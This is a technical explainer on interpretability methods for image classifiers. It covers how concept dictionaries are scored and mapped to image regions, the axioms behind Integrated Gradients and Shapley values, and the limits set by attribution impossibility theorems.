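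The test failed for "Alaskan malamute". The combined crops got an average probability of only 0.26 for that breed and 0.42 for "Siberian husky". Herdt and Otero Baguer then trained a linear classifier to separate the activations that support one breed from those that support the other, and used it instead of DeepLIFT to select and weight the activations. The resulting concepts raised the probability of "Alaskan malamute" to 0.81. This result covers only one pair of breeds, but it illustrates that concepts typical of a class may not be the ones that distinguish it from its closest competing class.

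### What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Concept scores explain g(uVᵀ), the output for the reconstruction, whereas the network's actual output is g(a). If r is the part of the activation that the concepts fail to reconstruct, then a = uVᵀ + r, and at the last layer the actual logit is

y = (sum of the concepts' contributions) + r · w + b.

Suppose that r adds 1.5 in the worked example, so the network's logit is 4. The three contributions still add up to 2.5, and gradient times input is still optimal in all three tests, because the tests also start from the reconstruction. The tests therefore can't detect that more than a third of the logit comes from outside the dictionary.

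The theorems hold for any dictionary, including one made of random vectors. They guarantee that the scores are right for the concepts given, but not that the concepts are coherent, stable or complete. If two dictionaries divide the same activation differently, the optimal methods will give different lists of important concepts.

A small reconstruction error can still cause a large error in the logit, because the missing part may lie in a direction to which the class is very sensitive. A large reconstruction error can also leave the logit almost unchanged. The most direct check is to run both the activation and its reconstruction through g and compare the outputs. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score is a related check for a whole dataset, but it is more lenient, since the small trained network can learn to make up for some of what the concepts leave out. A high score therefore shows that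 the concepts carry enough information to predict the classes, but not that the network uses them in this way.

### Earlier layers

The proofs depend on the last layer being linear, as Fel and colleagues emphasise. At earlier layers, g contains non-linear functions, so one concept's effect can depend on another concept.

Suppose that at an earlier layer either "front wheel" or "rear wheel" adds 4 to the logit, and both together also add 4. "Headlight" adds 3, so the logit with all three is 7. The best single concept to delete is "headlight", which lowers the logit to 4. The best pair to delete is the two wheels, which lowers it to 3. Since the best pair doesn't include the best single concept, no ranking can be optimal at both steps, and the argument for the last layer doesn't hold here. The methods also give different scores, as they did for the muzzle and the ears. Occlusion gives each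 wheel 0, while Shapley values give each wheel 2.

In Fel and colleagues' experiments on a ResNet50, concept scores did better on all three tests towards the end of the network, on average across eight attribution methods. This fits the theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of linearity, because the dictionaries were also better at the last layer. The result favors scoring at the last layer, but concepts there can be blends that are hard to interpret, and splitting them requires an earlier layer.

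*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) measures how concepts in one layer contribute to a concept in a later one. The output to explain is the match between the later layer's activation and the later concept's vector. The paper removes concepts from the earlier layer in order of importance, by setting their coefficients to zero, and records how fast the match declines. Integrated Gradients consistently did best in both this deletion test and the insertion test. These experiments support using it where the theorems do not apply, though the evidence comes only from the networks and dictionaries in that paper.

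A more radical solution is to change the network. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and computes the logits from its reconstruction, so whatever the concepts fail to capture cannot affect the prediction. The classifier is built from B-cos layers, which have no constant terms. In place of a ReLU, they multiply each weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. Each output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on the input. Several such layers in a row also reduce to one weighted sum, so the contributions of the concepts at any layer add up to the logit. For one picture of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow in an early layer accounts for 4.3% of the logit.

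Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that these contributions outperform approximate measures of concept importance and that the classifier remains competitive on ImageNet. However, their method requires a network built for the purpose, so it cannot explain an ordinary network already in use.

Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, they can also differ from the effects of removing concepts. For example, a B-cos unit might multiply its weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and two concepts with coefficients (3, 4), the input points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1, the output is 5 and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. Without the first concept, the weighted sum is 3.2 and the cosine falls to 0.8, which gives an output of 2.56. Removing a concept with a contribution of 1.8 therefore lowers the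 output by 2.44, because it also lowers the cosine that multiplies the other concept's contribution.

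## How concepts are traced back to regions of the image

Several concept methods use attribution twice, first from the output back to the concepts to score each one, and then from a single concept back to the pixels to produce a heatmap for that concept. The second step is needed because the scores alone don't show where in the image the network detected a concept. For example, if "wheel" contributes 3 to the logit for "sports car", the network may have detected the car's own wheels or those of a bicycle parked beside it.

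CRAFT's explanation of the class "chain saw" in a ResNet50 shows the whole chain:

1. **Extract.** Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) finds six concepts in the activations of crops from training images.
2. **Score.** Sobol indices measure how much each concept affects the "chain saw" output.
3. **Locate.** For a given photograph, Grad-CAM produces one heatmap per concept, with the concept's coefficient as the output to explain instead of the logit.
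4. **Illustrate.** The user looks at the crops with the highest coefficients for each concept and gives it a name.

The last two steps can correct each other. If the crops suggest the name "saw blade" but the heatmaps for new photographs repeatedly highlight the log underneath, the name is probably wrong.

### What the second attribution explains

An attribution method can trace either a concept's coefficient or its contribution to the logit back to the pixels. A map of the coefficient shows which pixels led the network to detect the concept, while a map of the contribution shows which pixels changed the logit through the concept.

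At the penultimate layer, a concept's contribution is its coefficient times a fixed effect per unit, so the gradient maps of the coefficient and the contribution differ only by a constant factor, which is negative if the concept counts against the class. At earlier layers, the two maps can differ completely. Suppose again that either a front wheel or a rear wheel is enough to add 4 to the logit, and both are clearly visible. A map of the "front wheel" coefficient marks the front wheel, but a gradient map of its contribution is blank because a slightly weaker front wheel would leave the logit unchanged.

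### CRAFT's concept attribution maps

CRAFT maps the coefficient. In a convolutional network it averages each activation over all positions before the factorisation, so the coefficient has no position of its own and the method has to recover one. With the concept vectors V fixed, the coefficients of a new image are the non-negative numbers u that minimise

½ ‖a − uVᵀ‖², where a = h(x).

A gradient map requires the derivative of a coefficient u with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, this is the derivative of u with respect to the activation a, times the derivative of a with respect to the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation gives the second factor. The first is harder to get because u comes from an iterative algorithm rather than a formula.

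One shortcut would be to solve uVᵀ = a as an ordinary system of equations, using what mathematicians call a pseudo-inverse. Fel and colleagues reject this because it ignores the requirement that the coefficients be non-negative. Backpropagating through every step of the solver would respect the requirement but take much more computation. They use the implicit function theorem instead. The best u satisfies a set of optimality conditions, F(u, a) = 0, however the solver found it. If a changes slightly, u has to change in whatever way keeps F at zero, which gives

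∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a.

For this problem, a coefficient of zero has a derivative of zero, provided a tiny change to the activation would not make the coefficient nonzero. The derivatives of the other coefficients are the entries of (V₊ᵀV₊)⁻¹V₊ᵀ, where the columns of V₊ are those coefficients' concept vectors.

A layer with two neurons shows what the non-negativity requirement does. Let the vector for "wheel" be (1, 0) and the vector for "headlight" be (1, 1).

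| Activation and method | Wheel coefficient | Headlight coefficient | Derivative of "wheel" with respect to the two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), CRAFT | 2 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| (1, 3), CRAFT | 0 | 2 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 3), pseudo-inverse | −2 | 3 | (1, −1) |

In the second row, the best non-negative solution contains no wheel, so the gradient map for "wheel" is correctly blank. The pseudo-inverse gives minus two units of wheel, so its map would colour pixels for a concept that is not there.

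With this derivative, any gradient-based attribution method can produce a concept map. Methods that need only outputs, such as occlusion, are simpler. In occlusion, the user hides a region, computes the new activation, solves for the coefficients again and records how far each one has dropped. Each run returns every coefficient, so the same set of hidden regions works for all the concepts.

CRAFT's maps have the same faults as the attribution method used to produce them. The chain saw maps come from Grad-CAM and are therefore coarse. They also show only where a concept is present, so a bright patch on the vegetation is not evidence that vegetation mattered to the prediction. The Sobol indices measure how much each concept mattered. In tests with people, adding the maps to the list of concepts made a clear difference in one of three tasks.

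### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation maps one channel's contribution to a logit onto the pixels of the image. It first runs ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from the logit back to an inner layer, which gives each channel there a share of the relevance. It then sets the relevance of every channel except the chosen one to zero and continues back to the pixels. At that inner layer, the outer sum in the LRP rule therefore runs only over the neurons in the chosen channel. Below that layer, the pass is unrestricted.

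Suppose the logit is 10 and three channels receive relevance of 6, 3 and 1. A separate pass for each channel then produces three heatmaps whose pixels add up to 6, 3 and 1, apart from what the biases absorb. Because each step of LRP only multiplies and adds relevance, the three heatmaps add up, pixel by pixel, to the ordinary one. The method therefore splits the ordinary heatmap by concept. For a pixel on a St Bernard's muzzle, the ordinary heatmap might show only a total score of 0.5, while the separate heatmaps show that 0.4 comes from a channel for the shape of the muzzle and 0.1 from a channel for fur.

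A user can also restrict the pass at two layers, for example to relevance that goes through "dog head" in a late layer and "fur" in an earlier one. As example images, the method uses those in which the channel had the most relevance rather than those in which it was most active. The choice matters when relevance and activation differ, as they did for the car photograph in which Zeiler and Fergus found a channel that responded strongly to lettering. A coefficient map would mark the lettering, but a map from concept relevance propagation would show it only faintly if the lettering contributed little to the logit for "car".

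In its basic form, the method treats each channel as one concept. If a channel responds to several unrelated things, its heatmap mixes them. The heatmaps also depend on the choice of LRP rule.

### Concept activation regions

A concept activation vector comes from a flat boundary between activations that contain a concept and activations that do not. Concept activation regions, a generalisation from 2022, allow boundaries of other shapes. Suppose a layer has a single neuron, with values near 0 for zebra stripes, near 4 for pinstripes and near 2 for plain surfaces. A linear classifier fails because no single threshold separates striped from plain. A kernel classifier can succeed because it classifies each new activation by its distance from stored examples. The activations it classifies as containing the concept form a region, which may consist of several separate pieces.

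To locate the concept in an image, the method measures how close the activation is to the two sets of examples:

ρ(a) = average of k(a, a⁺) − average of k(a, a⁻).

Here a⁺ stands for the examples with the concept, a⁻ for those without it, and k for a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two activations move apart. Since ρ(h(x)) is a single number computed from an image, any attribution method can divide it among the pixels. With Integrated Gradients, the pixel scores add up to the difference in ρ between the image and the baseline.

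This calculation doesn't use the class, so the map shows where the evidence for "striped" is but not whether stripes affected the prediction. As with concept activation vectors, the result can also reflect anything else the user's examples have in common, such as grass.

### Starting from names

In CRAFT and concept relevance propagation, a person names each concept after looking at examples. Two methods from 2026 start with the names.

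*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD). A language model first proposes 25 concepts for a class, which are visible features such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. To find them in a training photograph, LAD divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and makes 49 copies, each with a thin red circle around a different cell. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, then scores how well each copy fits a caption such as "a photo of whiskers". For each concept, the 49 scores form a rough map of where it appears in the photograph.

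NMF, the usual factorisation method, learns both the coefficients and the concept vectors. LAD instead uses the CLIP scores as the coefficients and learns only the vectors that best reconstruct the classifier's activations from them. For a new image, it keeps the vectors fixed and calculates the coefficients at each position from the classifier's activations, without CLIP. LAD enlarges these coefficients to the size of the image to produce the heatmap, so it doesn't need a second attribution step.

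Fel and colleagues argued against factorising position by position because ICE, which does this, in their view treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. That need not happen if each position is a separate row of the matrix, as in LAD, because the same vector then represents grass wherever it occurs. The more serious problem is that the map is accurate only if the activations at each position describe the pixels directly beneath it, which is doubtful in deep networks.

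Akash and colleagues compared four methods on a ResNet34 and 500 ImageNet classes. Their deletion score measures how much removing the most important concepts damages the prediction, so higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

FACE is a version of NMF that also tries to preserve the classifier's outputs. When Akash and colleagues let LAD learn its coefficients freely instead of taking them from CLIP, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The named maps therefore affect which directions the method finds, as well as labeling them.

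Good scores do not guarantee that the maps mark useful regions. On photographs of skin lesions, most of LAD's concepts marked the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin, although the diagnostic detail was inside the lesion. The deletion score was only 0.418, compared with 0.954 on photographs of the retina. Akash and colleagues attribute the low score to evidence that remains in the lesion's interior after the concepts are removed. Still, the edge is a reasonable place to look for some named concepts, such as "irregular shape".

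The percentages that LAD prints beside its maps are also easy to misread. They give each concept's share of the rebuilt activation, which measures how present the concept is rather than how important it is.

*ConEx* combines presence and relevance in one map. It too begins with text descriptions of a class, and a segmentation model then outlines each described feature in the training images. The vector for a concept is the average activation of segments that show it minus the average activation of segments that show other concepts. For a convolutional network, *ConEx* builds the map in three steps:

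1. At each position, it adds up the channels, weighted by the concept vector, and sets negative totals to zero. After scaling, this gives a presence between 0 and 1.
2. It uses LRP to find the relevance of each channel to the class at each position, and adds up the relevance of the channels that favour the concept.
3. It multiplies the two numbers.

For the concept "yellow" in a photograph of a bird, the calculation might look like this:

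| Position | Presence | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Yellow flower | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wing | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Only the beak is both yellow and relevant. *ConEx* combines the concepts in a single heatmap by giving each one a weight. To compute the weight, it blanks out the region where the concept's presence is above average and measures the relative drop in the class probability. This weight has the usual weakness of occlusion, since the blanked image may be off-manifold.

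*ConEx* reports better results than earlier methods on faithfulness, segmentation and concept quality, but it favours concepts that are features of the object itself. It selects concepts partly by how closely they jointly cover the area of the labelled object, and including a patch of lawn beside a dog makes that match worse. If a classifier recognised St Bernards by the lawn around them, CRAFT could find a "grass" concept, as it found vegetation for "chain saw", while *ConEx* might have discarded it before the analysis began. *ConEx* suggests that concepts familiar to people may reduce the influence of spurious correlations, but they may reduce it in the explanation while the network continues to rely on those correlations.

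### A network designed for exact tracing

All these maps depend on a choice of attribution rule or on an assumption about positions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid both in FaCT by changing the network. Its B-cos layers make every concept coefficient a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights that depend on the image. If cₚᵢ is the part of concept i's coefficient that comes from pixel p, and eᵢ is the concept's effect per unit on the logit for this image, then

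contribution of pixel p through concept i = eᵢ × cₚᵢ.

The values for the individual pixels add up to the concept's contribution. In the school bus example, the "yellow" concept supplied 4.3% of the logit, so a heatmap can divide exactly that 4.3% among the pixels.

The cost is the same as for FaCT's concept scores: the method works only on a network that someone has built for the purpose.

### The difficulty with transformers

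Locating a concept is harder in a vision transformer because attention lets every patch token take in information from the whole image, starting in the first layer. The prediction also often comes from the class token, which has no position in the image.

For this reason, *ConEx* makes no concept maps for transformers and leaves the problem to future work. It does build concept vectors for them by averaging the tokens that overlap a segment at an intermediate layer, and it uses these vectors to explain whole classes. This averaging assumes that a token at that layer still carries information about its own patch, so position may be only partly lost.

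Akash and colleagues tried LAD on ViT-B/16, using the same 500 classes and the 14 by 14 patch tokens near the end of the network. The maps were diffuse. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and its outline, and the map for "cold blooded" covered the rock and water around a crocodile. A few concepts defined by colour or texture were located correctly, such as "yellow peel" on a banana. Some of the failures are weak evidence about transformers, because it is hard to say where "cold blooded" or a bear's "hunting stance" should appear. The elephant's ears are a fairer test, and LAD had located comparable parts well in convolutional networks.

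Deleting the concepts barely changed the prediction, giving a deletion score of 0.02, but Akash and colleagues warn against comparing this score with those for convolutional networks. They altered only the patch tokens and left the class token intact, which already held most of the information the network needed. Deleting every patch concept could therefore have little effect, however much the patches had contributed earlier.

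The same objection applies to the good results. LAD kept 98% of the original predictions on the transformer and scored 0.98 for insertion, which Akash and colleagues take as evidence that it rebuilds the activations well. But if the class token alone nearly determines the prediction, even a poor reconstruction of the patches would get similar scores. The reconstruction may be poor, because LAD's coefficients and vectors are both non-negative and cannot reproduce the negative entries that a transformer's tokens usually contain. The experiment therefore shows that reading the named concepts' positions off the last patch tokens works badly, but it doesn't establish whether those concepts matter to a transformer. Akash and colleagues propose following the class token's attention instead, with a deletion test that takes that token into account.

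### Whether a concept has a place

"Where is the wheel?" can mean where the wheel is in the photograph, at which positions in the layer the wheel concept's activation is high, or which pixels caused that activation. Concept maps are easiest to interpret when all three agree. The results for transformers show that a concept's activation can be high at positions that don't match the object's location in the photograph.

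In any network that uses context, the regions that activate a concept can differ from the regions where the concept appears. A classifier might detect "wheel" partly from the body of a car, because the two nearly always occur together. An accurate map of the causes would then highlight the car's body, and a user would probably take this for a mistake. The map would also score worse when compared with hand-drawn outlines, as in the segmentation tests for *ConEx*. Measuring the concept's importance by blanking out the wheels would give too low an estimate if the rest of the car were enough to keep the concept active.

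Some influences on a prediction, such as the absence of a concept, have no location in the image. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) test the influence of concepts without using pixels. They translate a classifier's activation into CLIP's space, where a text description supplies the vector for each concept, erase some of the concepts, translate the result back and check the prediction. One aim is to find the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when all the others in the vocabulary are erased. For cars that a ResNet18 classified correctly, one of the two most frequent sets under one erasure method contained only "flight", with a negative sign, which means that the activation points away from the concept.

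This approach avoids the problem of location but depends on how well the erasure works. In one check, Canizales and colleagues used a separately trained detector to measure "wheels" in the classifier's own activations for images with wheels. Erasing "wheels" lowered the detector's score from 0.92 to 0.79, while erasing the unrelated concept "ears" lowered it to 0.84. Much of the concept evidently survived, or the translation between the two spaces restored it.

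Strange results are also harder to investigate without a map. When CLIP mistook satellite images of seas and lakes for forest, one of the most widely applicable explanations was the combination of "smoke", "rat" and "duck". Even an imprecise heatmap might have shown which part of the water CLIP associated with a rat.

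## What mathematical proofs show

Heatmaps and concept scores are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no test they could think of could distinguish artefacts of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method. They therefore started from axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

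### The axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) | Gradient times input, in most networks |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs | Sobol indices, which stay the same when the output doubles |
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score | The gradient, when the output has saturated |
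| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | Shapley values with the conditional value function |
| Symmetry | Two features that the function treats interchangeably get equal scores if their values and baselines are equal | A path that changes x₁ before x₂ |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores | DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) |

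Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies sensitivity. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that this holds for Integrated Gradients but not for every method. For example, a method that always attributed the whole change in the output to the first feature would be complete. But if only the second feature differed from the baseline and the output changed, that feature would still get zero, which violates sensitivity.

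Completeness also needs a baseline. Without one, the scores would have to add up to f(x) itself. This is impossible for a nonzero constant function, because no feature affects its output and the dummy axiom therefore requires every score to be zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It defines attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, then adds these attributions up to explain a full model. The attributions chosen for the simple functions largely determine the result, as the baseline does in other methods.

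### Why Shapley values are unique

For a fixed value function v, which gives the model's output for each set of present features, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. Every value function that is zero when no features are present is a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which equals 1 when every feature in some nonempty set T is present and 0 otherwise. In each simple function, the features outside T have no effect, so they get zero by dummy. The features in T are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally by symmetry and completeness. Linearity then determines the scores for v from the scores for the simple functions.

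In the earlier example with the muzzle and the ears, either feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1. The value function is therefore "x₁ is present" plus "x₂ is present" minus "both are present". The score for x₁ is 1 + 0 − ½ = 0.5, as before.

SHAP, the family of methods that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, uses different axioms. *An Explainable AI-Based Fault Diagnosis Model for Bearings* lists them as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy corresponds to completeness, and missingness gives absent features a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall.

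Both versions take v as given, so neither defines what it means for a feature to be absent. According to Sarpong and Commey, the interventional and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent. Each value function then has its own unique set of Shapley values, such as the 0.5 and 0.25 in the earlier example.

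### Why Integrated Gradients needs extra axioms

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues made two uniqueness claims, neither of which is true as stated. The first was that path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second was that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

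The first relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project. Lundstrom and colleagues note that in that setting, extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, whereas a network's output can fall as well as rise. The theorem also covers only paths on which each feature moves steadily towards its final value. Other paths satisfy the same four axioms. For example, let f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and follow a path that

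1. raises x₁ to 1, then x₂ to 1;
2. lowers x₁ to 0, then x₂ to 0;
3. raises x₁ to 1 again, then x₂.

The scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but the score for x₁ is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output.

Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such cases with an additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over steady paths. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both belong to this family, so these axioms give no reason to prefer one over the other.

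*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives a counterexample to the second claim. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same value and the same baseline, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others without breaking the axiom.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn corrected this claim by adding the requirement that scores stay the same after a change of units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated Gradients is the only method based on a single steady path that satisfies both this requirement and symmetry. They also proved that other sets of axioms uniquely identify it. One set includes proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that this makes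 more sense for dividing a return among investors than for scoring a network's inputs.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterise Integrated Gradients by how it treats products of powers. For f = x₁³x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it gives x₁ a score of 0.75 and x₂ 0.25, in proportion to the exponents. Shapley values give each 0.5. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, using an example with an exponent of 100. However, the split that Integrated Gradients gives depends on how the feature is encoded. If the model received z = x₁³ instead of x₁, the same output would be zx₂, and Integrated Gradients would also give 0.5 each. The axiom about units covers only rescaling and shifting, not cubes or square roots. This matters for photographs because image files usually store brightness on a non-linear scale. Shapley values with a fixed baseline would not change with the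 encoding, because they use only the outputs with each feature at its baseline or actual value.

The axioms do not guarantee stable scores either. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which Integrated Gradients can be hypersensitive to small changes in the input. The function max(x₁, x₂) shows how this can happen. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₂ at (1, 1.01) and to x₁ at (1.01, 1). At exactly (1, 1), the scores are undefined because the gradient does not exist anywhere along the path.

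These theorems show which formula to use once someone has chosen a baseline, but they don't determine the baseline itself. A different baseline gives different scores that satisfy the same axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that a single best method is unlikely to exist and that users should choose axioms to suit the application.

### When different methods give the same scores

Some methods that look different give identical scores under certain conditions. In a network of ReLU neurons with no constant terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every activation, including the output, by the same number. The gradient is therefore the same at every point between zero and the input, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient times input.

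DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores in this network if the reference is also zero. Every neuron is then zero at the reference, so the ratio of a ReLU's change in output to its change in input is 1 if it is active and 0 if it is inactive, the same as its gradient. Sarpong and Commey note that the basic LRP rule gives these scores too, provided that the stabiliser ε is negligible. Agreement between these four methods on such a network is therefore no evidence that any of them is right. The equivalence no longer holds when the network has constant terms. In the first network for the muzzle and the ears, LRP gave each feature 0, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave each 0.5.

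Sarpong and Commey also report that DeepLIFT converges to Integrated Gradients when the changes in the input are small. The reason is that the ratio of two small changes approaches a gradient.

Agreement is widest for additive models, in which the output is a sum of functions of one feature each:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

For an additive model f(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ), Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a fixed baseline all give feature i the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). This score is the exact change in the model's output when the feature moves from its baseline to its actual value, but it doesn't show how the output varies between those two values.

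### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this omission can make the scores useless for some questions. Consider two functions of a single feature t, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

- f(t) = t
- g(t) = 4t up to t = 0.5, and 3 − 2t after that

Both f and g go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives t a score of 1 in both cases. But at the input, the slope of f is +1 and the slope of g is −2, so a slight increase in t raises f and lowers g. Nobody can tell from the score whether the output will rise or fall.

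Suppose a user has a rule that uses the score to predict whether a slight increase in t would raise the output. The score is 1 for both functions, so the rule must give "yes" with the same probability p for each. It is then correct for f with probability p and for g with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the score and flipped a biased coin.

The theorem extends this to any rule for reading the scores of a complete and linear method. The rule's lowest chance of being right among models for which the answer is "yes", plus its lowest chance among models for which the answer is "no", is at most 1, so in this worst-case sense the rule cannot beat random guessing.

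One of the result's two conditions is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave one way near the input and completely differently further away. The function's total change between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input can then take any value, whatever the slope at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily satisfy this condition. Linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere, so dividing a feature's score by the change in that feature gives the slope exactly.

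The other condition is that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the question is about. A random baseline need only lie outside it some of the time. If the baseline in the example were 0.9 instead of 0, the scores would be 0.1 for f and −0.2 for g, and their signs would give the right answers.

When there are several features, the proof relies on linearity to ensure that adding a function of one feature to the model changes only that feature's score. Integrated Gradients has this property, as does interventional SHAP, the only form of SHAP the proof covers. Conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

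The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores of Integrated Gradients, which satisfies completeness and linearity. Later papers often describe it differently. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. The theorem also does not show that the scores are useless for the networks people actually train, because a worst case may be rare. The score of 1 correctly answers a different question, which is how much the output changes between the baseline and the input.

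The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient is not complete. By definition, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a slight increase, but it is less reliable for large changes. At t = 1, the gradient of g is −2, which would suggest that lowering t to 0 raises the output by 2, but the output falls by 1.

### Asking the model directly

The theorem also applies to practical tasks, such as detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature like a watermark, or recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would lead to a different decision. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define the task precisely and then run the model on inputs that answer the question. In the example, evaluating both functions at t = 0.99 gives 0.99 and 1.02, which is enough to tell them apart.

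A user seeking recourse can try possible changes at random. If one in twenty would work, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The search takes far longer if only a rare combination of changes works. It is also limited to the question the user thought to ask, whereas a heatmap may draw attention to something unexpected.

One response to the theorem is to give up its axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024), which presents an attribution method for large models, cites the theorem as a main motivation for making the method neither complete nor linear. Without completeness, the scores do not have to add up to the prediction. The theorem therefore does not apply to the method, but this does not prove that its scores are any more informative.

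*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) compares the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues with its own impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions. It describes their theorem as showing that linear models cannot capture highly complex ones, and calls this unsurprising. That description leaves out the question of what users can infer from scores. The product x₁x₂ illustrates the difficulty with simple functions. At (1, 1), setting x₁ to 0, x₂ to 0, or both to 0 lowers the output by 1. To match the first two drops, each feature needs a score of 1, but the scores then add up to 2 and overstate the drop when both are set to 0. A single score for the pair avoids the problem, and *Sum-of-Parts* proves a positive result for groups of features.

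### Does the limit apply to concepts?

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for input features. Applying it to concepts is an inference from its conditions. Attribution methods for concepts explain g(uVᵀ), a function of the concept coefficients u, and the theorem does not depend on whether the variables are pixels or coefficients.

At the penultimate layer, each logit is a linear function of the coefficients, so the theorem's limit should not apply. If a "wheel" coefficient of 2 contributes 3 to a logit, each unit of "wheel" adds 1.5, however large the change. This is consistent with the theorems showing that several concept scores are optimal at this layer. A class probability is not linear, but a softmax of linear scores is still far from the rich class of models that the theorem requires.

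The limit should return at earlier layers, because the rest of the network contains non-linear functions. If t in the example is the coefficient of "wheel", a complete method again gives the concept a score of 1 whether slightly increasing "wheel" would raise or lower the logit. How closely the worst case applies depends on how many non-linear layers remain and which activations are possible. *Interpretability*, a forum post, recommends Integrated Gradients for attributing an activation to the activations in an earlier layer. This recommendation is based on the same four axioms as the original uniqueness claim, so the corrections to that claim should apply here too.

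The remedy takes less work with concepts because a user has far fewer coefficients than pixels to change, although some of the altered activations may be off-manifold.

Accurate scores can mislead readers about the data even when the network is linear. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel out noise. Gradients, LRP, Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give these variables non-zero importance. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, the first neuron responds to both and the second to brightness alone. If a logit equals the first neuron minus the second, brightness has no effect on the logit, but the second neuron still gets a negative score in any bright image.

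Scoring concepts can remove this problem. If the dictionary contains (1, 0) for stripes and (1, 1) for brightness, one unit of stripes adds 1 to the logit and one unit of brightness adds 1 − 1 = 0. Both scores are then correct, but only because the dictionary has the right vectors.

### When a dictionary is unique

A dictionary rebuilds the activations as A ≈ UVᵀ. For any invertible matrix M,

UVᵀ = (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ),

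so without further constraints, many dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well. The choice between them can change the sign of a concept's score. Suppose the logit is 2a₁ − a₂ and an image has the activation (7, 7).

| Dictionary | Coefficients | Contributions | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 7 and 7 | 14 and −7 | 7 |
| (4, 3) and (3, 4) | 1 and 1 | 5 and 2 | 7 |

Both sets of contributions are complete, and each is exact for its own dictionary. The second concept's contribution to the class is negative under the first dictionary and positive under the second. Both dictionaries contain only non-negative numbers, so the constraint of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows both.

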